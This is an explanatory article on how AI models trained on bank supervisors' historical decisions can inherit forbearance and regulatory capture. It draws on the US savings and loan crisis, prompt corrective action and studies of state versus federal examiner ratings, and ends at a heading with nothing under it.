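# Training AI on regulators' past decisions when those decisions contain forbearance and capture

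## What regulatory records contain and how a model learns from them

Regulators keep records of their decisions, such as firms' ratings and closures. Each record pairs the facts of a case with an official's decision, so the archive is an obvious source of training data for artificial intelligence (AI). An engineer can fit a model to thousands of these pairs to predict or recommend decisions in new cases. But officials sometimes depart from their own rules and treat a firm leniently because a politician has called or the firm has promised to improve, and the files seldom mark those decisions as exceptions. A model fitted to the archive can therefore learn the officials' leniency as well as their expertise. Many of the documented cases of such leniency come from bank supervision, where the archives go back decades and later bank failures expose some of the errors.

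### From examination to closure

A US bank operates under a charter, a licence from either the federal government or a state. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with federal charters. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. They share the work with a federal partner, either the Federal Reserve (the central bank) or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

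Banks send their supervisors financial data every quarter. Typically every 12 to 18 months, a team of examiners also inspects the bank. They pull a sample of loan files, check how the bank has graded its own loans, question the managers and write a report. The report includes a confidential CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Examiners score the six components that give the rating its name: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They then use their judgement to set an overall rating, rather than averaging the six scores. A bank with a 1 or 2 is in good standing. A 3 brings closer supervision and usually higher insurance premiums, and a 4 or 5 puts the bank among the FDIC's problem banks. Managers therefore have strong reason to contest a downgrade from 2 to 3.

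The report also lists faults. The bank's board has to correct the serious ones, which are called "matters requiring attention". If it does not, the agency can seek a private agreement, and after that it can issue a public order, impose a fine or remove an executive. As a last resort, the chartering agency closes the bank and the FDIC takes over as receiver. The law requires some steps once capital falls below set levels, but most decisions before that depend on examiners' judgement.

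A decision record is the regulator's stored file on a case, and its parts suit different kinds of model. The financial data can serve as inputs and the rating as a ready-made label. The examiner's text can train a language model, and a model can use the sequence of actions (a finding in March, still no order by December) to guess what the agency was trying to achieve. The records also have important gaps. They seldom include the telephone call in which a superior asked for patience, and they don't show the true condition of a bank that nobody examined. Statisticians call this second gap the problem of selective labels, because the truth is available only for cases that the institution chose to inspect or act on.

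Even an entry as plain as "resolved" needs interpretation. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, reports in its annual account of that work (ECB, 2026) that its core IT system now sorts findings by severity. Banks can also confirm online that they have fixed a fault, which lets supervisors close minor findings sooner. This may be a sensible use of staff time, but the data a model learns from could then contain the same entry for a repair that an inspector rechecked and one that only the bank declared.

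### Forbearance, capture and deference

Forbearance is a regulator's choice not to apply a rule or take an action that its own standards call for, given the facts. For example, an examiner forbears by signing a rating of 2 after finding loan losses that fit a 3. Capture is when regulatory decisions serve the regulated firm's interests over the public's because of career interests, politics, dependence or a shared outlook. Deference is when a regulator accepts a firm's account or promises instead of using independent judgment or enforcement.

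Deference, forbearance and capture overlap. Forbearance often comes about through deference, and capture is one explanation for it. But an agency may also forbear because it lacks the money to close a failing bank or fears a panic. Forbearance is therefore not always corrupt, and its defenders would add that it is not always a mistake. It is defined only by the gap between the decision and the standard.

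Justified leniency leaves no such gap. Suppose a bank's capital looks thin in the quarterly data, but its owners have already signed a contract to put in more and the rules let the examiner count it. A 2 is then the correct rating. In the data, this bank and the one that got forbearance can look identical. Telling them apart requires a reference standard, an independent measure such as a re-inspection or later losses. Later losses are unreliable for judging a single case, because a sound bank can fail through bad luck and a weak one can recover, but they work better across many cases.

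Noise is variation between decision-makers or occasions that averages out over many decisions. Systematic bias is error that leans in one direction across many decisions, so more data of the same kind does not remove it. Whether an error is noise or bias can depend on which set of records is considered. A lenient examiner adds noise to a national archive in which stricter colleagues offset the leniency, but adds bias to the files of a district where that examiner signs every report.

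### Three ways to learn from decisions

*The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report to the G20 by the Bank for International Settlements, describes training as the phase in which a model takes in historical data and adjusts its internal parameters to fit observed outcomes. In a regulatory archive, the observed outcome is usually a decision, and training does not check whether that decision was right. The report also warns that opaque models make biases harder to detect, especially when the training data are biased.

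Imitation learning trains a model to make the decision that a human was recorded making in the same situation. The model takes in a balance sheet and an examiner's notes and returns a rating.

A reward model scores decisions instead of making them. It learns the scores from human choices, usually between pairs of options. If an examiner left a bank's rating at 2 when the alternative was a downgrade to 3, training pushes the score of "leave at 2" above the score of "downgrade". Engineers then use the reward model to train or steer another model, which learns by trial and error to produce decisions with high scores.

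Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal that would explain observed choices. If an agency keeps letting insolvent banks stay open, the method looks for the mix of aims that would make this a sensible choice, as economists have done with actual bank closures.

Agencies have good reason to be interested in such methods, because nobody has written down what good supervision maximises. In the speech *Artificial intelligence and supervision*, Machado (2025), an ECB representative on its Supervisory Board, says there is "no well-defined target function to be optimised". Without a written target, past decisions are the nearest substitute, so any bias in them becomes part of the target.

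### Why noise fades and bias stays

The standard penalty for training a model to predict decisions is log loss. If the model gave probability *p* to the decision that the examiner in fact took, the penalty is −ln *p*. That is zero for full confidence in the right answer and very large for near-certainty in the wrong one. Now take one kind of case, and let *q* be the share of recorded decisions that were downgrades. A model that predicts a downgrade with probability *p* pays, on average,

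L(*p*) = −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

The slope of this curve is (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) − *q*/*p*, which equals zero only at *p* = *q*, and because the curve is convex, that point is the minimum. So the model gets the lowest loss by predicting the recorded decision rate for that kind of case. The formula does not include the rate that the rules call for. This result assumes plenty of data and a model flexible enough to treat each kind of case separately. A less flexible model blends similar kinds of case, which adds errors without removing the bias it learns from the records.

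The same result applies to large language models. They are also trained with log loss, but they predict the next word instead of a rating. Suppose that in seven reports out of ten, examiners follow a description of weak controls with a sentence about management's commitment to fix them. A model that fits those reports well will produce such a sentence about as often.

The recorded share is *q* = *s* − *b* + *e*, where *s* is the share that the standard calls for, *b* is the lean towards leniency and *e* is chance. With 100 files and a share near 40%, chance typically moves the recorded share by about five percentage points. With 10,000 files, the effect is about half a point. The lean *b* does not shrink as files are added, so collecting more of them from the same agency gives a more precise estimate of *s* − *b* rather than of *s*.

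In an invented example, 100 banks have identical files, down to the examiner's notes. Under the standard, 90 of them should be downgraded. The other 10 have a fact in their favour that never reached the file, such as a signed contract for new capital. The record shows 40 downgrades. If all 40 banks deserved them, then 50 banks kept their rating through forbearance and 10 through justified leniency, and a model cannot tell the two groups apart.

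Noise alone cannot explain a downgrade rate that settles at 40% over many files when 90% of them warrant a downgrade. Examiners must also be biased against downgrading. If their errors drop as many needed downgrades as they add needless ones, the total for 100 files stays at 90. If carelessness reverses every decision with the same probability, the share moves towards one half. Getting one decision in ten backwards lowers the expected number of downgrades to 82, and deciding by coin toss would still produce about 50.

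A well-fitted model predicts a 40% chance of a downgrade for each of the 100 banks. The consequences depend on how the agency turns that number into a decision.

| How the decision comes about | Downgrades per 100 files |
|---|---|
| Examiners apply the standard correctly | 90 |
| Examiners decide as they did in the record | 40 |
| The model draws at random, using its predicted probability | about 40 |
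| The model always gives the likelier decision | 0 |
| The agency downgrades every file with a predicted chance above 30% | 100 |

Much classification software outputs the more likely decision by default. Here it would downgrade no banks, so its output would be more lenient than the regulators were, even though the model's probabilities match the record perfectly.

The same default can also remove leniency. Suppose examiners downgraded 70 of another 100 identical files, when the standard called for downgrading them all. The model gives each file a 70% chance of a downgrade, so it downgrades all 100. Always choosing the likelier decision exaggerates whatever majority the record holds. Whether an agency's decisions become more lenient or stricter overall depends on how many kinds of weak bank its examiners usually spared.

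Training with a reward model can produce the same result. The usual formula calculates the probability that an examiner prefers one decision to another from the difference between the two decisions' scores. Fitted to the 100 files with 40 downgrades, the reward model scores "no downgrade" above "downgrade" by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. A model trained purely to maximise that score chooses "no downgrade" every time. Engineers normally add a penalty for straying from the model's starting behaviour. For a model that starts out indifferent between the two decisions, a penalty weight of 1 reproduces the examiners' 40% downgrade rate. Lower weights move the model further from that rate, to about 31% at a weight of 0.5 and less than 2% at 0.1.

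Leniency in one model can also make the next more lenient. Suppose examiners see the model's advice on the next 100 such files, accept it half the time and otherwise decide as before. The new record will contain 20 downgrades, and the next model will train on that record. A related risk, which Machado says the ECB has to manage, is that staff who routinely accept AI output without challenging it may eventually lose the ability to challenge it.

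### What supervisors use AI for now

Few supervisors had come close to that by early 2025. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025) surveyed 42 financial authorities between January and March of that year for the Financial Stability Institute, an arm of the Bank for International Settlements. Thirty-two were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI (software that composes text) in supervision, but only 12 had anything in use. They mostly used it to process documents, such as by drafting inspection reports or summarising banks' submissions, often with public tools like ChatGPT. These tools were mostly optional for staff, and only one authority had an application that a supervisory process required.

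That picture is old for this field, and later documents update only part of it. The latest US guidance concerns banks' models. On 4 November 2026 the OCC, which now writes "super intelligence (SI)" for AI, gave its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use it. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announces the framework, and the framework itself, OCC (2026), covers uses from credit decisions to fraud detection. It does not set rules for models that the agency might train on its own files. The state agencies' playbook that Pape describes is also for inspecting AI at banks. Barr (2026), *some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a speech by a Federal Reserve governor from the same month, still uses the term "artificial intelligence".

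Whether a tool inherits leniency from past files depends mainly on how it uses them. The most limited use is search. The Bank Examiner Search Engine, in service since June 2025 according to the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025*, returns the documents an examiner asks for "in original unaltered form". According to Machado, the ECB's Athena searches and summarises millions of pages, and its Medusa gathers supervisory findings and measures, with search functions and statistics. The ECB has since added large language models to Athena and introduced assistants for data queries and document review. In September 2026 a Greek news report, iefimerida.gr's *ΕΚΤ* (2026), described the ECB's supervisory arm as turning to AI to compare findings and measures across the whole system. Two months later the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), a paper for euro-area finance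 ministers, described digital tools as important for making supervision more efficient.

Machado expects greater consistency, among other benefits, and comparing teams should reduce noise. Comparison can show that one team treats a fault more gently than ten others do, but it can't reveal leniency that all eleven share. Leaving the documents unchanged doesn't make a search tool neutral either, because an examiner who searched the 100 invented files for precedents would find 60 banks that kept their rating.

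Past files have more influence when a tool drafts from them. One authority in Prenio's survey supports a body that settles disputes between financial firms and their customers. The authority is developing a chatbot that will search the body's past cases, answer questions from its decisions and draft summaries, so that similar cases get similar treatment. If the body has favoured firms in the past, similar treatment would preserve that favour. Many tools of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question, without retraining the model. Any tilt then comes from the retrieved passages, so the log-loss result does not describe how the archive affects the answer. Since December 2022, the Federal Reserve has used a simpler program, with lower stakes, that suggests messages about faults in the data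 that firms submit, based on similar past messages.

Tools that score or sort firms come closest to making supervisory decisions. One in Prenio's survey reads auditors' reports on payment companies, grades the companies' compliance and helps supervisors choose which to examine next and which should face enforcement. Since October 2023 the Federal Reserve has used a model to sort community banks into risk tiers and to set how intensively examiners look at each. Its listed data are banks' financial reports, not past ratings, but it still affects the regulatory record because it influences where examiners look hardest and so which faults they can record. A related pilot predicts whether a bank will suffer an "adverse outcome". If that means an examiner's downgrade, the model learns the examiner's leniency. Bank failure would be a better target, though not fully independent of regulators' judgment,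 since a regulator decides when a bank closes. ADAM, a program at Brazil's central bank, has a different target. According to the BIS, it identifies borrowers whose lenders have understated the likely losses on their loans.

No machine in these descriptions issues a bank's rating or closes a bank by itself. Machado says that Heimdall, the ECB tool that reads questionnaires about candidates for senior posts at banks, "does not decide". The BIS expects most central banks to keep using assistants of this sort in the near term and to prepare for autonomous agents that could later take over narrowly defined tasks.

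Two unfinished projects in the Federal Reserve's inventory come closer to imitating past decisions than anything it has deployed. One is an econometric model, "based on historical ratings", to support the analysis of banks between visits. The other models bank ratings with the help of news articles, and its results are meant to form part of the quality control of examinations. The inventory lists neither as high-impact, and a human would still sign the rating. But a quality check built on past ratings flags ratings that depart from past practice, whatever the reason. In the example of the 100 invented files, it would flag the examiner who applied the standard and downgraded 90 banks.

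## The US savings and loan crisis: forbearance written into the rules and the accounts

Forbearance can happen without any examiner breaking a rule. In the 1980s, US authorities kept hundreds of insolvent savings institutions open largely by lowering the standards, so many of the decisions on file complied with the rules at the time. The authorities also loosened the accounting rules, so the files contain biased financial figures as well as biased decisions.

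### How insolvent thrifts stayed open

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took short-term deposits from local savers and lent the money as long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. They had their own regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which also ran their deposit insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, thrifts had to pay savers more while their existing mortgages kept earning the old rates.

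According to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, the industry lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. By the end of 1982, 415 of its 3,287 thrifts were insolvent on tangible capital, meaning their debts exceeded their assets once intangible items were left out. A national commission later estimated that closing them would have cost about $25 billion, while the insurer had $6.3 billion.

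Many officials thought the losses existed only on paper and would vanish once interest rates fell. The Bank Board cut the minimum capital from 5% of insured deposits to 4% in November 1980 and to 3% in January 1982. It still gave new thrifts 20 years to build up to the full ratio, and it still applied the ratio to average deposits over five years, which favoured thrifts that grew fast. Under these rules, an owner who put in $2 million could hold $1.3 billion of assets by the end of the first year.

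Changes in the accounting rules then raised the capital that thrifts reported. From September 1981, a thrift that sold mortgages at a loss could spread the loss over ten years and list the remaining loss as an asset. The insurer could buy certificates from a weak thrift, usually with the insurer's own promissory notes, and the Board counted the certificates as capital. From late 1982, the Board also counted a rise in the appraised value of a thrift's own offices as capital.

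The change with the widest effect allowed thrifts, from July 1982, to write off goodwill over as long as 40 years instead of ten. Goodwill is the asset a buyer records when it pays more for a firm than the firm's net assets are worth. The Board wanted healthy thrifts to take over insolvent ones without asking the insurer to cover the whole shortfall. The industry's goodwill grew from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion in December 1983, when it made up two-thirds of regulatory capital.

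At the end of 1984, 71 thrifts were insolvent by the regulatory accounts and 695 by tangible capital. Enforcement depended on the regulatory figure, so the Board had little basis for acting against the other 600 or so. It also had too few enforcement lawyers, generally no more than five, and they pursued only the strongest cases and compromised on the terms of orders. Until 1987, examiners had no authority to grade a thrift's loans by the likelihood of repayment. In the south-western district, examinations fell by a third after the office moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. The archive is therefore thin for the region that later produced some of the worst losses, and a missing enforcement order may mean only that no lawyer was available.

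### Pressure from Congress

By 1985 the Board wanted to be stricter. Its chairman, Edwin Gray, told Congress that October that the insurer needed about $15 billion. Romer and Weingast (1991), in *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle*, argue that Congress was the main source of forbearance over the next two years. In 1986 Jim Wright of Texas, the House majority leader, took the bill to fund the insurer off the calendar after Texas bankers and property developers complained about regulators. The bill came back only after Gray assured Wright that regulators would cooperate with the state's ailing thrifts.

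That bill failed, and in August 1987 Congress passed a law that provided $10.8 billion, with no more than $3.75 billion in any one year. The law also let thrifts in depressed areas stay open with capital of 0.5% of assets instead of 3%.

Healthy thrifts also had reason to resist a larger fund, because they would have to pay for it. Romer and Weingast tested this on a House vote in May 1987, when members rejected an increase from $5 billion to $15 billion by 258 to 153. They estimated that a typical Democrat outside the banking committee had a 41% chance of supporting the increase if the member's state had one healthy thrift per district, and a 19% chance if it had ten. They found no significant separate effect of campaign money from the two largest industry committees, although the data missed some payments. Romer and Weingast saw this as ordinary politics, in which members helped the constituents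 who were paying attention, and taxpayers were not among them. The FDIC puts more weight on the White House in the early 1980s, when the Treasury and the budget office pressed for measures that would not immediately add to the deficit.

The most notorious intervention concerned Lincoln Savings, a California thrift controlled by Charles Keating. In April 1987, five US senators who had received campaign money from Keating and his associates met the regulators who were examining Lincoln. The government did not take over the thrift until April 1989. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which replaced the Bank Board as regulator that year, said Keating used Lincoln like a "private coffer". The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Lincoln CEO Targeted in New Recovery Action* reports that one method was to have Lincoln send its parent company $94 million for taxes that it did not owe, an arrangement that a federal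 judge called looting.

Lincoln also had help from a former regulator. The Bank Board's director of examinations left for a law firm and within months was on the team helping Lincoln comply with federal rules (Granelli, 1991). That doesn't prove the director was lenient in office, but capture can work through such career links. Neither the job move nor the senators' meeting would appear in Lincoln's quarterly data. A model trained on those data would be given only two more years of records from a thrift that the regulator chose to leave open.

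### What the delay cost

The case for waiting was that lower interest rates would restore the value of old mortgages. Rates fell after 1982, and some thrifts recovered. *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts* (DeGennaro and Thomson, 1992), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, tested whether waiting worked overall. Of 4,038 thrifts, 996 failed the minimum capital standard at the end of 1979. The paper's sample was the 952 that remained after excluding those that closed or merged during 1980.

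DeGennaro and Thomson first estimated the cost of closing all 952 thrifts in 1980. Thrift accounts listed mortgages at the amount still owed, so they recalculated the value of each type of asset and debt from the gap between the interest it paid and the market rate. By this method, a mortgage that pays 8% for another 12 years is worth about 82 cents on the dollar when new ones pay 12%. Including legal and administrative costs, they estimated that prompt closure would have cost $8.36 billion.

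They then followed the thrifts until July 1992. By then the authorities had closed 361 of them directly, at an estimated cost of $49.7 billion. Discounted to 1980 at the interest rates on government debt, that is $20.34 billion, more than twice the price of closing all 952 at the start. Even the highest estimate for prompt closure, $14.71 billion, is about $5.6 billion lower. (The paper gives this last gap as $6.73 billion, which does not match its own figures.)

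The comparison leaves out several costs of waiting. For example, another 103 thrifts in the sample merged into outside thrifts that later failed, and DeGennaro and Thomson counted those mergers as costing nothing. But the cost of prompt closure is also an estimate, because regulators didn't close these thrifts promptly, and the method can't show how much of the later loss came from the property slump of the late 1980s.

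Thomson (1993), in *The Cost of Buying Time*, concludes that most of the evidence suggests forbearance was costly, but cites a study by George Benston and Mike Carhill that found it not particularly so. The cost also seems to depend on how a regulator forbears. The FDIC gave similar relief to the savings banks it insured, but it limited their growth and had the money to close the worst of them, and their failures cost far less.

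Part of the reason for the thrifts' losses is that an insolvent firm with insured deposits has little to lose. If a risky loan pays off, the owners keep the gain, and if it fails, the insurer bears the loss. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Hundtofte (2017), in *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?*, looked for its effects on whole states. The measure of forbearance was the share of a state's banking assets in institutions that had capital below 3% of assets and stayed open, added up over 1984 to 1988. (Results were similar with a 5% cut-off.)

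Regulators may have been more patient where the economy was already weak, so a simple comparison of states could mislead. Hundtofte therefore used differences among the Bank Board's 12 regional districts in staffing and in how quickly they dealt with failing thrifts. The study predicted each state's forbearance from the average in the other states in its district and from whether the state had historically chartered savings banks, which came under the better-funded FDIC. It then compared states within the same broad economic region.

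During the forbearance years, house prices rose about 2.2 percentage points a year faster in a state at the 75th percentile of forbearance than in one at the 25th. States with more forbearance also had higher job creation and job destruction, but the effect on total output was unclear. After 1989, when Congress replaced the regulator and paid for closures, house-price growth was about 4.5 points lower in the 75th-percentile state than in the 25th. A one-standard-deviation increase in forbearance was associated with annual output growth about one point lower.

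These estimates assume that leniency elsewhere in a district affected a state's economy only through leniency in that state. That assumption would be wrong if a slump spread across state lines for other reasons. But a comparison of counties on either side of state borders also found that incomes grew more slowly after 1989 where forbearance had been greater. If Hundtofte is right, forbearance helped cause the property slump that complicates the Cleveland estimate.

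The delay also matters when using later outcomes as a reference standard. A check in 1985 on the decisions of 1983 would have found house prices rising faster in the more lenient states, so a model trained on two-year outcomes could have learned to associate leniency with good results.

### A sound thrift on paper

The FDIC history explains the goodwill rule with a single mortgage, but the same arithmetic works for a whole thrift. In an invented example, a thrift owes depositors $100 million and holds mortgages with $100 million still to be repaid. The mortgages pay 8%, well below the market rate, so they would sell for $80 million. Investors take over the thrift for nothing, put in $5 million of cash, and record the $20 million shortfall as goodwill.

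| $ million | Regulatory accounts | Tangible accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages at market value | 80 | 80 |
| Cash | 5 | 5 |
| Goodwill | 20 | not counted |
| Total assets | 105 | 85 |
| Deposits | 100 | 100 |
| Capital | 5 | −15 |
| Capital as a share of deposits | 5% | −15% |

According to its regulatory accounts, the thrift would have passed even the old 5% requirement. But if it closed that day and sold its assets, depositors or their insurer would be $15 million short. The accounting also raises reported profit by $1.5 million a year for the first ten years, because writing off the goodwill over 40 years costs $0.5 million a year, compared with $2 million under the ten-year rule.

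Property lending also distorted profits. In one of the FDIC's examples, a developer asks for $1 million for two years. The thrift adds $240,000 of interest and a $40,000 fee to the loan, then pays itself both out of the money it has lent. The thrift can report income, and the loan can look healthy, before the developer has paid anything.

The regulatory figures given to a model therefore show a sound thrift. The Board's decision to leave it open followed from those figures and complied with the rules, so an auditor who checked decisions against the rules would not mark it as forbearance. Detecting the leniency requires an outside standard, such as the thrift's market value.

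Deleting or relabeling the bad decisions does not solve this. Suppose 100 thrifts report capital of 5%. Forty of them back it with cash and good loans, and the other 60 have only goodwill. The Board left all 100 open. If an engineer deletes the 60 bad decisions, the remaining 40 files all pair "5%" with "leave open", and the model will leave open the next insolvent thrift that reports 5%. If the engineer instead changes the 60 labels to "close", the model will give every thrift that reports 5% a 60% chance of closure. Choosing the likelier decision would close the 40 sound thrifts too.

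The model needs an input that separates the two groups, which here could be the goodwill figure in the accounts. The training data would also need corrected labels, because a model fitted to the Board's own decisions would learn to count goodwill as capital, as the Board did.

Other losses did not appear in the accounts. DeGennaro and Thomson estimate that 897 of the 952 thrifts they studied had a market value of zero or less at the end of 1979, before the Board had relaxed any rules. A year later, only 43 thrifts in the whole industry were insolvent on tangible capital, because the books still carried old mortgages at face value. To estimate these losses, an engineer would have to revalue the assets using market interest rates, as DeGennaro and Thomson did.

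### Prompt corrective action

The cleanup cost about $160 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132 billion. In 1991 Congress tried to prevent a repeat with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act. Its central reform, prompt corrective action, took effect in December 1992 and requires regulators to step in when a bank's capital falls below set thresholds.

A bank with capital below about 4% of assets generally counts as undercapitalised and must submit a plan to rebuild it. If the ratio falls further, the regulator can make the bank issue new shares and can limit the interest it offers on deposits. Once tangible capital falls to 2%, the regulator normally has 90 days to close the bank or take over its management. Thomson welcomed the reform because it limited regulators' discretion and made them directly accountable.

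Tangible capital excludes goodwill, so the rule would catch the thrift in the table. But the rule still relies on the values in the bank's books. If the same thrift had $5 million in cash and carried its mortgages at $100 million, it would report tangible capital of 4.8% of assets and would not trigger the rule.

Modern banks more often get into trouble because borrowers stop paying, but the same weakness remains. Using confidential records of US bank examinations from 2000 to 2023, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) found in *Supervising Failing Banks* that only about a quarter of the banks that failed had first been subject to prompt corrective action. More than 80% had faced some public enforcement action by a federal agency, so regulators had usually noticed the trouble. In the year before failure, 70% of these banks' ratings were a 5, the worst on the CAMELS scale.

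One likely reason is that reported capital falls too late. Many failing banks reach the lowest capital category only just before they close, which leaves little time for a formal order. Banks have some freedom over when to recognise a bad loan, and examiners often have to make them do it. In the quarter after an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30% chance of revising its reported capital down and a 2% chance of revising it up. Over the five years before failure, the ratio of capital to assets fell by about nine percentage points, about four of them through revisions to reports the bank had already filed. Correia and colleagues also find that stricter supervision causes banks to recognise more losses.

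When these banks failed, the FDIC lost an average of 23 cents per dollar of their assets. Some of that loss came from legal fees and selling assets at poor prices, but a rule meant to close banks while they still have 2% capital should normally lead to much smaller losses.

A model trained on prompt corrective action orders would learn this delay. About three-quarters of the failed banks would appear in its data as cases that needed no order, and it would learn from the orders themselves to wait for reported capital to fall.

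Databases of bank reports usually hold the final, revised version, which includes the losses that examiners made the bank recognise. A model trained on these figures may look accurate in tests, but an agency using it to decide which banks to examine next will have to run it on first filings, which no examiner has corrected. Records of the revisions exist from 2007 onwards, so for those years an engineer can train the model on the reports as first filed and use the later corrections to measure the errors in them.

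## State and federal examiners rating the same banks

Economists could use market interest rates to check the failing thrifts' official accounts. Most bank ratings have no such outside check, but at thousands of small US banks, state and federal examiners take turns leading the inspection and use the same CAMELS scale, so their ratings can be compared. If one side is regularly more lenient at the same banks, the two cannot both be applying the standard correctly.

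### Why rotation measures leniency

State-chartered banks answer to both a state and a federal agency, and in 1994 Congress acted to spare them two inspections in the same year. The federal agencies began accepting a state examination in place of every other one of their own, so state and federal teams typically alternate. As a rule, only banks rated 1 or 2 with no more than $10 billion in assets take part.

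Comparing two agencies' average ratings would not measure leniency, because banks choose their charters and a weak bank may look for a gentle regulator. The mortgage lender Countrywide, for example, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 after its previous regulators had become more critical of its property appraisals and some of its loans. When state and federal examiners rotate, the schedule determines which of them examines a bank. Some banks will deteriorate just before a federal visit and others just before a state visit, but over thousands of banks these differences in timing cancel out.

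Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, applied this idea to 45,102 ratings of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. Their basic equation was

*R* = *α* + *δ* + *βF* + *ε*,

where *R* is the rating, *α* is a constant for each bank, *δ* is a constant for each quarter and *ε* is chance. *F* equals 1 if a federal agency led the examination and 0 if the state did. The two constants remove whatever is always true of a bank and whatever affected all banks at once, so *β* measures how much the rating of the same bank changes with the examiner.

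On a scale where higher ratings are worse, the estimate of *β* was 0.095. A gap of that size would result if about one federal examination in ten ended a full notch worse than a state examination would have. It is nearly a third of the usual variation in a single bank's rating over time. Federal examiners made 62% of the 5,946 downgrades and 69% of the downgrades to a 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal decisions. The gap was widest for the management score, where examiners have the most discretion.

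The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state officials' professional association, objected to the first draft, arguing that state and federal examiners both take part in many inspections and agree on the rating, so it shouldn't be credited to one side (CSBS 2012). But sharing the work would make state-led and federal-led ratings more alike, so the true difference in standards is probably larger than 0.095. Some banks also adjusted their figures in the six months before a federal visit, which would narrow the measured gap further.

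CSBS's stronger objection was that a harsher rating is not necessarily correct. It argued that state examiners know local conditions and that, in a general downturn, outside scrutiny makes it harder for any examiner to give a 2 than a 3. Rotation alone cannot show which ratings are correct, because it only compares examiners with each other.

### Why state examiners were milder

Later outcomes give some support to the federal examiners' ratings. Agarwal and colleagues found that the gap between federal and state ratings was about 40% wider in a state whose rate of bank failures was one standard deviation higher. In states with wider gaps, banks had also repaid less of their government aid from the 2008 crisis, and the FDIC sold failed banks' assets at deeper discounts.

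Individual banks showed a similar pattern. A bank was more likely to become a "problem bank" later if federal examiners had rated it more harshly than state examiners had. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because examiners' own ratings decide which banks count as problem banks. Failures and sale prices depend less on those ratings, but a deep local slump could both cause bank failures and make state examiners reluctant to add to the damage.

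The data suggest such reluctance. A one-standard-deviation rise in a state's unemployment rate widened the gap between state and federal ratings by about half, and weaker house prices widened it too. State officials apparently gave more weight than federal ones to local jobs and lending. Resources mattered less. States that had more experienced examiners, or spent more of their budget on training, were somewhat closer to the federal standard, but the number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.

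To test whether the hope of a job in finance made state examiners lenient (the "revolving door"), the researchers used examiners' online CVs to count how many had left for such jobs. States with more departures had narrower gaps between state and federal ratings, although the revolving-door explanation predicts wider ones. The researchers took this as a sign that those states had better examiners. Convictions of public officials for corruption did not predict leniency either.

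Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues wrote in the first draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* (2012) that regulatory capture could explain some of the differences between states. The published version (2014) instead reports "no support for regulator self-interest". This doesn't rule out every form of capture, because states were more lenient with larger banks. Those banks pay them higher fees, but they also employ more people and are harder to examine, and the data are not enough to separate these reasons.

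Rotation also changed the ratings. Before it began, many state-chartered banks faced federal examiners at every inspection. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar nationally chartered banks and thrifts over the two years before and after rotation began. Relative to the others, the state-chartered banks' ratings improved by about 0.08 points, and these banks also reported fewer bad loans. A model trained on ratings from both periods could treat better ratings caused by the new examination schedule as evidence that the banks had become sounder.

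### What a stricter examiner did in the 2008 crisis

Correia and colleagues used the same rotation to estimate how examiners' strictness affects a bank. They began with banks whose last four examinations before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 had alternated between state and federal teams. Banks whose latest examination was led by a state team were due for a federal one in the worst part of the crisis, while the others were due for a state one. At the end of 2007, both groups had an average rating of about 1.58 and capital of about 11% of assets.

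Federal agencies could send extra teams to banks that worried them, so a simple comparison of banks by who examined them might make strict examiners appear to have caused the trouble that attracted them. The researchers therefore used the earlier rotation to predict which banks would have a federal-led examination in the 18 months after Lehman's failure, and based their estimates on that prediction. This method, called instrumental variables, assumes that the rotation affected banks only by influencing who examined them.

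A single early visit had lasting effects because examiners were short of time and kept returning to the banks they had already identified as troubled. From mid-2008 to the end of 2013, the more strictly supervised banks were rated 0.22 points worse on average, more than twice the gap that Agarwal and colleagues found. They also faced more enforcement actions.

| Outcome | Effect of early federal examination | Sample average |
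|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure by the end of 2013 | 3.2 percentage points higher | 3.4% |
| Time from Lehman's failure to the bank's closure | 432 days shorter | 962 days |
| Insurer's loss on a failed bank, as a share of its assets | 9.2 percentage points lower | 22% |
| Growth in lending from mid-2008 to the end of 2013 | 5.8 percentage points lower | 14% |

The failure estimate draws on about 3,600 banks. The effect was twice as large at banks in areas where house prices had done worst, which is what one would expect if strict examiners were uncovering real losses. The estimates of closure time and the insurer's loss rest on only 116 failed banks, and the loss estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

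The lower loss is also hard to interpret. Faster closure gives banks less time to gamble with insured deposits, but Correia and colleagues calculate that speed explains at most about a third of the saving. Strict examiners probably also closed some healthier banks, which would lower the average loss per failure without reducing losses on the others. Because strictness caused more failures, the insurer's total losses could have been higher.

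Lending fell partly because strict examiners made banks stop renewing loans that borrowers were unlikely to repay. But business lending also fell, although business loans defaulted less often than property loans, and banks cut branches and staff. So some sound borrowers probably lost access to credit. By the end of 2018 the researchers could no longer find a clear difference in lending.

They conclude that "some temporary forbearance can nonetheless be optimal" as a way to support credit in a crisis, but they do not say whether US supervision is too strict or too lenient overall. Tomy (2026), discussing the paper at a conference, likewise said that the experiment shows that strictness has effects, but not how strict examiners should be. If an engineer relabelled every mild state rating as an error, a model trained on those labels would learn to avoid any leniency that usefully supports credit,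 along with the harmful delay.

### Training a model on two standards

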